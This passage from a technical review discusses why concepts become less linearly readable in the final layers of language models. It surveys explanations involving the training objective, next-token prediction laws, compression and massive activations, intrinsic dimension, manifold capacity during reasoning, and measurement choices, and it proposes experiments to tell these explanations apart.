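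Differences between models can't explain all of this variety. Three of the studies included Gemma-2-2B, but they used different probes and texts. Scientific topics were most separable at its layer 25, while the truth score rose most at layer 14. Inflection was readable at every depth in the group of small models that included Gemma-2-2B.

More often, a middle layer is nearly as good as the best one. This holds for language identity, inflection, space and time, and truth in Llama 3 8B, and it may help explain why middle layers do well on benchmark averages. Suppose accuracy on one concept falls from 95% at the first layer to 85% in the middle and 60% at the last, while accuracy on another rises from 60% to 85% to 95%. Their average is 77.5% at both ends and 85% in the middle, even though neither concept peaks there. This effect can't fully explain Skean and colleagues' results, because they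 found an intermediate layer that beat the last one on nearly every individual task.

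## Why linear readability falls in the last layers of language models

The rise in a concept's linear readability is easier to explain than the later fall. Attention has to bring information from the earlier words into the last token's vector, and some concepts, such as truth, then need further steps. Word identity needs neither, which is probably why it is readable from the start and only becomes less so.

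The fall is more puzzling, because a transformer block adds its output to the residual stream and doesn't replace what is already there. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and a later block adds either 3 or −3 to it, depending on which word is likely to come next. Favourable reviews are now at 4 or −2 and unfavourable ones at 2 or −4. If all four values are equally common, the best boundary on this coordinate classifies only 75% of the reviews correctly. But if a second coordinate also records what the block added, a linear probe can subtract it and recover the sentiment perfectly. Later blocks therefore make a concept harder to read only when a linear probe can't subtract what they add.

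There are at least five explanations for why this might happen. They are compatible with one another, so more than one may be right.

### What the training task requires

For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. Its last layers should therefore separate contexts with different next tokens, even if contexts that differ in other ways become harder to separate.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, point out that a token's vector has two roles. It helps predict the output at its own position, and it supplies information to other tokens through attention. In a left-to-right model, the second role ends with the last block's attention step, because no later token attends to the vector after that. Training then does nothing to preserve information that doesn't help predict the next token.

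Voita and colleagues tested the effect of the task by training the same six-layer transformer on three different tasks, with the same texts and initial weights. One version predicted the next token, one filled in masked tokens as BERT does, and one encoded sentences for translation. At each layer, they sorted the token vectors into 10,000 clusters to estimate the mutual information between a token's vector and the token itself.

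| Training task | Information about the current token, from the first layer to the last |
|---|---|
| Next token | Falls steadily |
| Masked tokens | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | Falls only slightly |

The explanation predicts this. In a model that predicts the next token, the current token becomes less important because the next one is usually a different word. A model that fills in masked tokens, however, has to output the token at the current position, and a translation model has to pass on what each word was. The recovery doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because a token's vector can regain information from the other tokens in the sentence.

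Voita and colleagues got nearly the same curves with a second measure. They mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and counted how many of each occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. They also studied grammatical labels that describe how a word combines with the words to its left and right. Across the layers of the next-token model, the left half of the label became more important to the arrangement of the vectors and then less important, while the right half, which concerns words not yet in the model's input, gained importance.

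Some of the difference could come from the models' inputs, because the next-token model saw only the preceding words while the other two saw the whole sentence. Also, neither measure is a linear probe, and linear probes give different results for BERT. Li and Subramani found that word identity became harder to read with depth in every group of models. The decline was steepest in BERT and DeBERTa, where we would expect a recovery if this explanation were right. BERT has an extra nonlinear layer between its last block and its word predictions, so perhaps the word becomes linearly readable only there.

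Probes also provide some evidence. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018), which Voita and colleagues cite, studied an older kind of network, the recurrent network. Probe performance at labelling grammatical phrases improved up to a certain layer of a language model and then declined, but in a translation encoder it kept improving up to the top layer.

### A law for next tokens

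If the last layers specialise in the next token, the next token itself should become easier to read all the way to the output. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report that it does, and at a constant rate. They number the tokens in a model's vocabulary and use linear regression to predict the next token's number x from a layer's representation. If x̂ is the prediction and x̄ the average, the prediction residual is

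PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)².

It is 1 if the representation is no help and 0 if the predictions are perfect. Their law is

PRₗ ≈ ρ^(l−1) PR₁,

which has the same form as their law of data separation for image classifiers. It held in GPT, Llama, Mistral and phi models, and in RWKV and Mamba, which have no attention. The correlation between log PR and the layer number was about −0.98 or stronger in all of them.

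The change per layer can be very small, though. In GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so PR (the share of variation left unexplained) at the last of the 12 layers is still 0.993¹¹ ≈ 93% of its value at the first.

The token's number is also an odd thing to predict. If two equally likely continuations are tokens 100 and 20,000, the best prediction is 10,050, which belongs to an unrelated token. Lower numbers do tend to go to more common tokens, because most tokenizers build their vocabularies by merging frequent combinations first, so the regression may partly be predicting how common the next token is. When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, PR still fell with depth, but the law was no longer very clear. The law was also unclear when they used separation fuzziness with the next tokens as classes, although D tended to fall with depth.

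They also chose the texts favourably, trying eight collections and by default using the one that gave the strongest correlation for each model. With the RedPajama collection, PR fell, but not at a clearly constant rate. The evidence is therefore much better for a general decline than for equal steps.

Another measure gives a very different picture of how much each layer contributes. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied each model's own output weights to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output, and in several models the sharpest improvement came near the end. The logit lens trains no probe, so it only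 detects information that is already in the form the output weights require. Much of the late improvement could therefore come from converting existing information into that form.

Of He and Su's experiments, the most relevant to why other concepts fade used the same regression to predict earlier tokens. In GPT-2, Llama 3, RWKV and Mamba, the current and previous tokens became harder to predict with depth, while the next token and the one after it became easier. This agrees with what Voita and colleagues found in their next-token model and extends the result to much larger models and to designs without attention.

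The law also depended on the model's training task. BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, didn't follow it when predicting the next token, but they did, with some noise, when predicting masked tokens. So BERT's original training task may be part of the reason it didn't follow the earlier law on film reviews. T5, which learned to fill in longer gaps, didn't follow the law even on its own training task.

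### More tokens than dimensions

In a classifier with ten classes, the output depends on at most ten directions of the last representation, so the network can keep other information in the remaining directions without affecting its answers. In a language model, the output generally depends on every direction, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the representation has dimensions. In *Linguistic Collapse*, for example, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories, using a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and representations of 64 to 1,024 dimensions.

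The scores for the next token are Wh, where h is the final vector after normalization and W has one row per token. When there are more tokens than dimensions, the columns of W can be linearly independent, and then any change in h changes the score of at least one token. Information irrelevant to the next token can therefore make the prediction worse, and removing it can lower the training loss. This effect may be weak, however, and a concept could remain in h as a displacement too small to affect the predictions much but large enough for a well-trained probe to detect.

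Full neural collapse is impossible in these models because a perfect simplex of 29,233 class means needs at least 29,232 dimensions. The classes also overlap, because the same context can have different continuations. Over half the text sequences began with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continued with a comma. A left-to-right model gives identical contexts identical representations, so no boundary can separate the sequences that continue with a comma from those that don't.

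Wu and Papyan still found that larger models with more training came closer to collapse. The variation within each next-token class became smaller relative to the distances between classes, and the class means spread out more evenly in all directions. Models closer to collapse also predicted new text better. These results show that language models group contexts by next token somewhat as image classifiers group images by class. This makes it plausible that other distinctions shrink near the output, as they do in the tunnels of image classifiers. But Wu and Papyan measured only the last layer, so their results don't show how the classes separate with depth.

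If so, a concept should stay readable to the extent that it helps predict the next token, which would explain why the readability of topics often falls less than that of sentiment in the last layers. This explanation is hard to test because one can nearly always think of a reason why a concept that stayed readable was useful for prediction. Toxicity is a possible counterexample. It was readable at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, although Palit and colleagues could remove most of its score there without ever changing the predicted token. The removal may still have changed the probabilities of other tokens, so this isn't decisive. A fair test needs a separate measure of usefulness, such as the mutual information between the concept and the next token.

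### Compression in the middle layers

The second explanation is that readability falls because compression ends in the last layers. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers are good for tasks other than next-token prediction because they compress the text, keeping its general content and discarding detail. The last layers then expand the representation again to predict a specific token.

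Their evidence is the prompt entropy. Put the vectors of a text's tokens into the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, and let pⱼ be σⱼ² divided by the sum of all the squares. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H is zero if all the vectors lie along one line and log m if they are spread equally over m directions. In Pythia, H drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, and the drop is deeper in larger versions. But H stays high throughout BERT and changes little across Mamba's layers, so the middle layers can outperform the last one without strong compression.

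Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the drop in entropy to a single token. In many language models, the first token's vector suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in an early layer, because a few of its coordinates take enormous values. These are known as massive activations. If M is the squared length of the first vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

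where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The reason is that σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the vectors can have along any one direction, and M + αR is their total along the direction of the first token.

If a text has 100 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. At least 99.99% of the total squared length therefore lies along one direction, and H is at most about 0.002 bits. If the 100 vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, H would be 6.6 bits.

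Experiments confirmed that the first token causes the drop in entropy. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first block's feedforward output for that token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. It also eliminated the large activation and the attention sink, which is the tendency of later tokens to direct most of their attention to the first one.

This weakens the compression explanation more than it supports it. In the example, the other 99 vectors are the same whether the first one has length 1 or 1,000. A probe on the last token doesn't use the first vector, so this kind of drop in entropy needn't make anything easier to read. The large vector could still affect readability indirectly, through attention, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that it does. The first token passes on very little information, so a token that attends mainly to it takes in almost nothing,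 which protects that token's vector from further mixing with other tokens. But the benefit would then come from reduced mixing, and low entropy would only be a side effect.

The position of the compression doesn't match the position of the best layers very well either:

| Study | Where compression occurs | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | A dip around the middle of Pythia | Often near the middle |
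| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | From about 20% to 85% of the depth, though it starts in the first layers of some models | Between 25% and 75% of the depth |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on multiple-choice questions and film-review sentiment, and repeated Skean and colleagues' 32 benchmark tasks on larger models. They describe the peak in accuracy as "precisely aligning" with the compressed phase, but that phase covers about two thirds of the network, so a peak near the middle would fall inside it even if the two were unrelated. Accuracy also began to decline while the representations were still compressed, so the end of compression can't have started the decline.

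*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. This sudden, lasting change does not fit well with accuracy that rises and falls gradually. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using layer 10 of Evo, a model trained on DNA, just before compression begins at layer 11. That choice was also based on numerical stability, and DNA may not behave like text.

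### A high-dimensional middle phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found instead that the middle layers use more dimensions. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, they measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay among the data. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1, however many coordinates it twists through.

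They estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. The distance to a point's 2k-th neighbour is therefore about 2^(1/d) times the distance to its k-th neighbour. This ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and only 1.07 in ten dimensions, so one can calculate d from the measured ratios.

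Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of the last token's representations in 20-token passages, using five models that each had 32 layers of width 4,096. It was in the tens in most layers. In four of the models it was highest between about layer 6 or 7 and layer 20, and in OPT, an older model, between layers 17 and 23. The peak was much lower when they shuffled the words in the passages, and untrained models had no peak, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

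According to this explanation, the middle layers represent many features of the text at once, and later layers keep mainly those needed to predict the next token. Representations began to do reasonably well on tests of grammar and meaning, and at classifying sentiment and toxicity, roughly at the peak in dimension. This is good evidence about the rise in readability but much weaker evidence about the fall, which would have to begin as the dimension drops again if the explanation is right.

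Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. Valeriani and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, mostly studied models of images and proteins. According to Cheng and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension in that study reached an early peak, fell into a valley and sometimes rose again, and the layers in the valley seemed to contain the most meaningful representations. Cheng and colleagues instead place the first processing of meaning in the layers at the early peak. Their view is better supported for text because they studied five language models, while Valeriani and colleagues studied one.

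Intrinsic dimension alone can't explain linear readability. In the first section's example of two rings, each ring is a curve with intrinsic dimension 1, both before and after the extra coordinate makes the rings linearly separable.

The high-dimensional phase and the compression both occur in the middle of Pythia without contradiction, because they describe different sets of points. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, including the enormous first one. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts, as a probe does, so their measure is more relevant to probing. The two measures also define dimension differently. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that intrinsic dimension stays about the same in wider models, while the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance grows in proportion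 to the width.

### Concepts that are separable only while needed

A model might also keep a concept easy to separate only while using it. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on logic puzzles such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). Their larger puzzles had 31 steps, each with a true-or-false answer. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, the main model, answered 254 of 256 puzzles correctly when it wrote out every step, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately.

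Because all the solutions had the same format, Chun and colleagues could line up 256 of them and ask how separable the answer to a given step was at each moment. Their measure, manifold capacity, needs no trained probe. Imagine projecting the representations onto a randomly chosen subspace and checking whether a flat boundary still separates the two classes. If N* is the number of dimensions this typically requires, the capacity for two classes is

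α = 2/N*.

Classes that are far apart relative to their spread remain separable in a few random dimensions, so their capacity is high.

At layer 20, the capacity for a step's answer spiked just before the model wrote it. It then dropped almost to chance level and spiked again, less strongly, when a later step used the answer. The second spike occurred even when the model had to write asterisks in place of the earlier answers, so the model wasn't just preparing to repeat them. The same pattern appeared in two other models and in a task that required checking a person's age, income and savings against a list of rules.

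Linear probes could still read an answer with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two steps, long after the capacity had fallen. A probe can use the direction that best separates the classes, whereas capacity depends on how well the classes separate in random directions. Chun and colleagues describe this as the difference between information that the model retains and information that is ready for use.

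They suggest that the model lets old answers fade to save space in the residual stream. But it isn't clear that space is short. Even 31 independent true-or-false answers need only 31 directions, and the model has far more dimensions than that. The representations also varied along only about ten directions throughout the solution.

These changes happen from one token to the next, so they can't directly explain a fall from one layer to the next. But Chun and colleagues also mapped capacity across all the layers. Capacity began to rise in layers 13 to 15, and the rise spread to all layers just before the answer. After the answer, capacity stayed high in the early layers but fell in the middle ones, so the old answer was no longer easily separable in the deeper layers.

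Something similar might happen in a benchmark where a model reads a review without being asked about its sentiment. The model has little use for the sentiment at the last token, so the concept may fade in the later layers. If so, the sentiment should stay readable there when the text ends with a question about it. The main objection to this explanation is that researchers usually measure the fall with probes, and in this experiment probe accuracy fell much less than capacity.

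### Pooling, scaling and the point of measurement

Part of the fall may come from how researchers measure readability. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers and are much longer near the output. Probes trained with a penalty on large weights or stopped early are sensitive to the scale of the vectors, so their accuracy could change with depth even if the information were equally readable in every layer.

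Normalising each token matters more than rescaling each coordinate. If each coordinate is multiplied by its own constant, linear regression can divide its weights by the same constants and make identical predictions. But it can't reproduce the effect of dividing each token's vector by its own length, because that step is nonlinear. He and Su normalised the vectors this way in most of their models, and their law was noisier when they didn't. Odonnat and colleagues likewise gained more from reading a normalisation layer than from moving to an earlier layer of the residual stream.

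Most current models normalise the final layer's vector before they use it to predict a token, so a researcher who reads the vector before normalisation is testing a representation that the model never uses in that form.

The evidence for compression also depends on where in a block entropy is measured. Skean and colleagues found the sharp drop in entropy only after a block added its results to the residual stream. Before the addition, the outputs of the attention and feedforward steps were only mildly compressed. This makes sense if the large activation stays in the residual stream after an early block writes it there.

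Pooling can mix the effects of depth and position. If the average over tokens includes the first token, it adds nearly the same large vector to every text's representation. In the example with 100 tokens, the first contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, while the rest together contribute at most 0.99. A linear probe can cancel a constant vector with its constant term, but the cosine similarity between any two texts would be close to 1. This affects the middle layers most, so it should lower their scores on tasks that use similarity, even though they are usually found to be best.

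Measurement problems probably explain some individual results, such as the apparent loss of Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, but they are less convincing as a general explanation. Odonnat and colleagues used the same pooling and the same type of classifier for every task, yet sentiment usually declined in the last layers while many other concepts did not. A poor measurement of the last layer should have affected every task.

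### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The clearest test of whether the training task causes the fall would change only the task. Voita and colleagues came close in 2019, but they also changed how much of the text the models could use, and they didn't use linear probes. A cleaner test would train several left-to-right transformers on the same texts, with one predicting the next token, another reproducing an earlier token and a third predicting the topic or sentiment of the text so far. If the task is responsible, each concept should become less linearly readable in the last layers only when the model's task doesn't require it. Odonnat and colleagues' fine-tuning test on image transformers had the expected result, but it changed the data along with the task.

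Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activations and measured the effect on entropy and attention. Testing whether compression explains the middle layers' advantage would also require fitting linear probes to every layer of the altered models. If the middle layers keep their advantage, low entropy isn't the cause. If they lose it, the attention sinks might still be responsible, since they disappear at the same time as the compression. The experiment would also need a control that makes an equally large change to some other token, in case any such damage flattens the curve of probe accuracy across layers.

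The high-dimensional phase ends later in OPT than in the other four models, so if the end of the phase causes the fall, the readability of sentiment should also start to fall later in OPT. To test whether concepts are separable only while needed, researchers could add a question about sentiment to half of the reviews and an unrelated question of the same length to the other half. This explanation and the one based on the training task both predict that sentiment will stay readable after the relevant question, since the answer is the next token. Their predictions differ if the model has to write an unrelated word before it uses the sentiment. Under the training-task explanation, the model has no reason to keep sentiment readable in the last layers at that word, but it might do so if it keeps concepts ready for later use.
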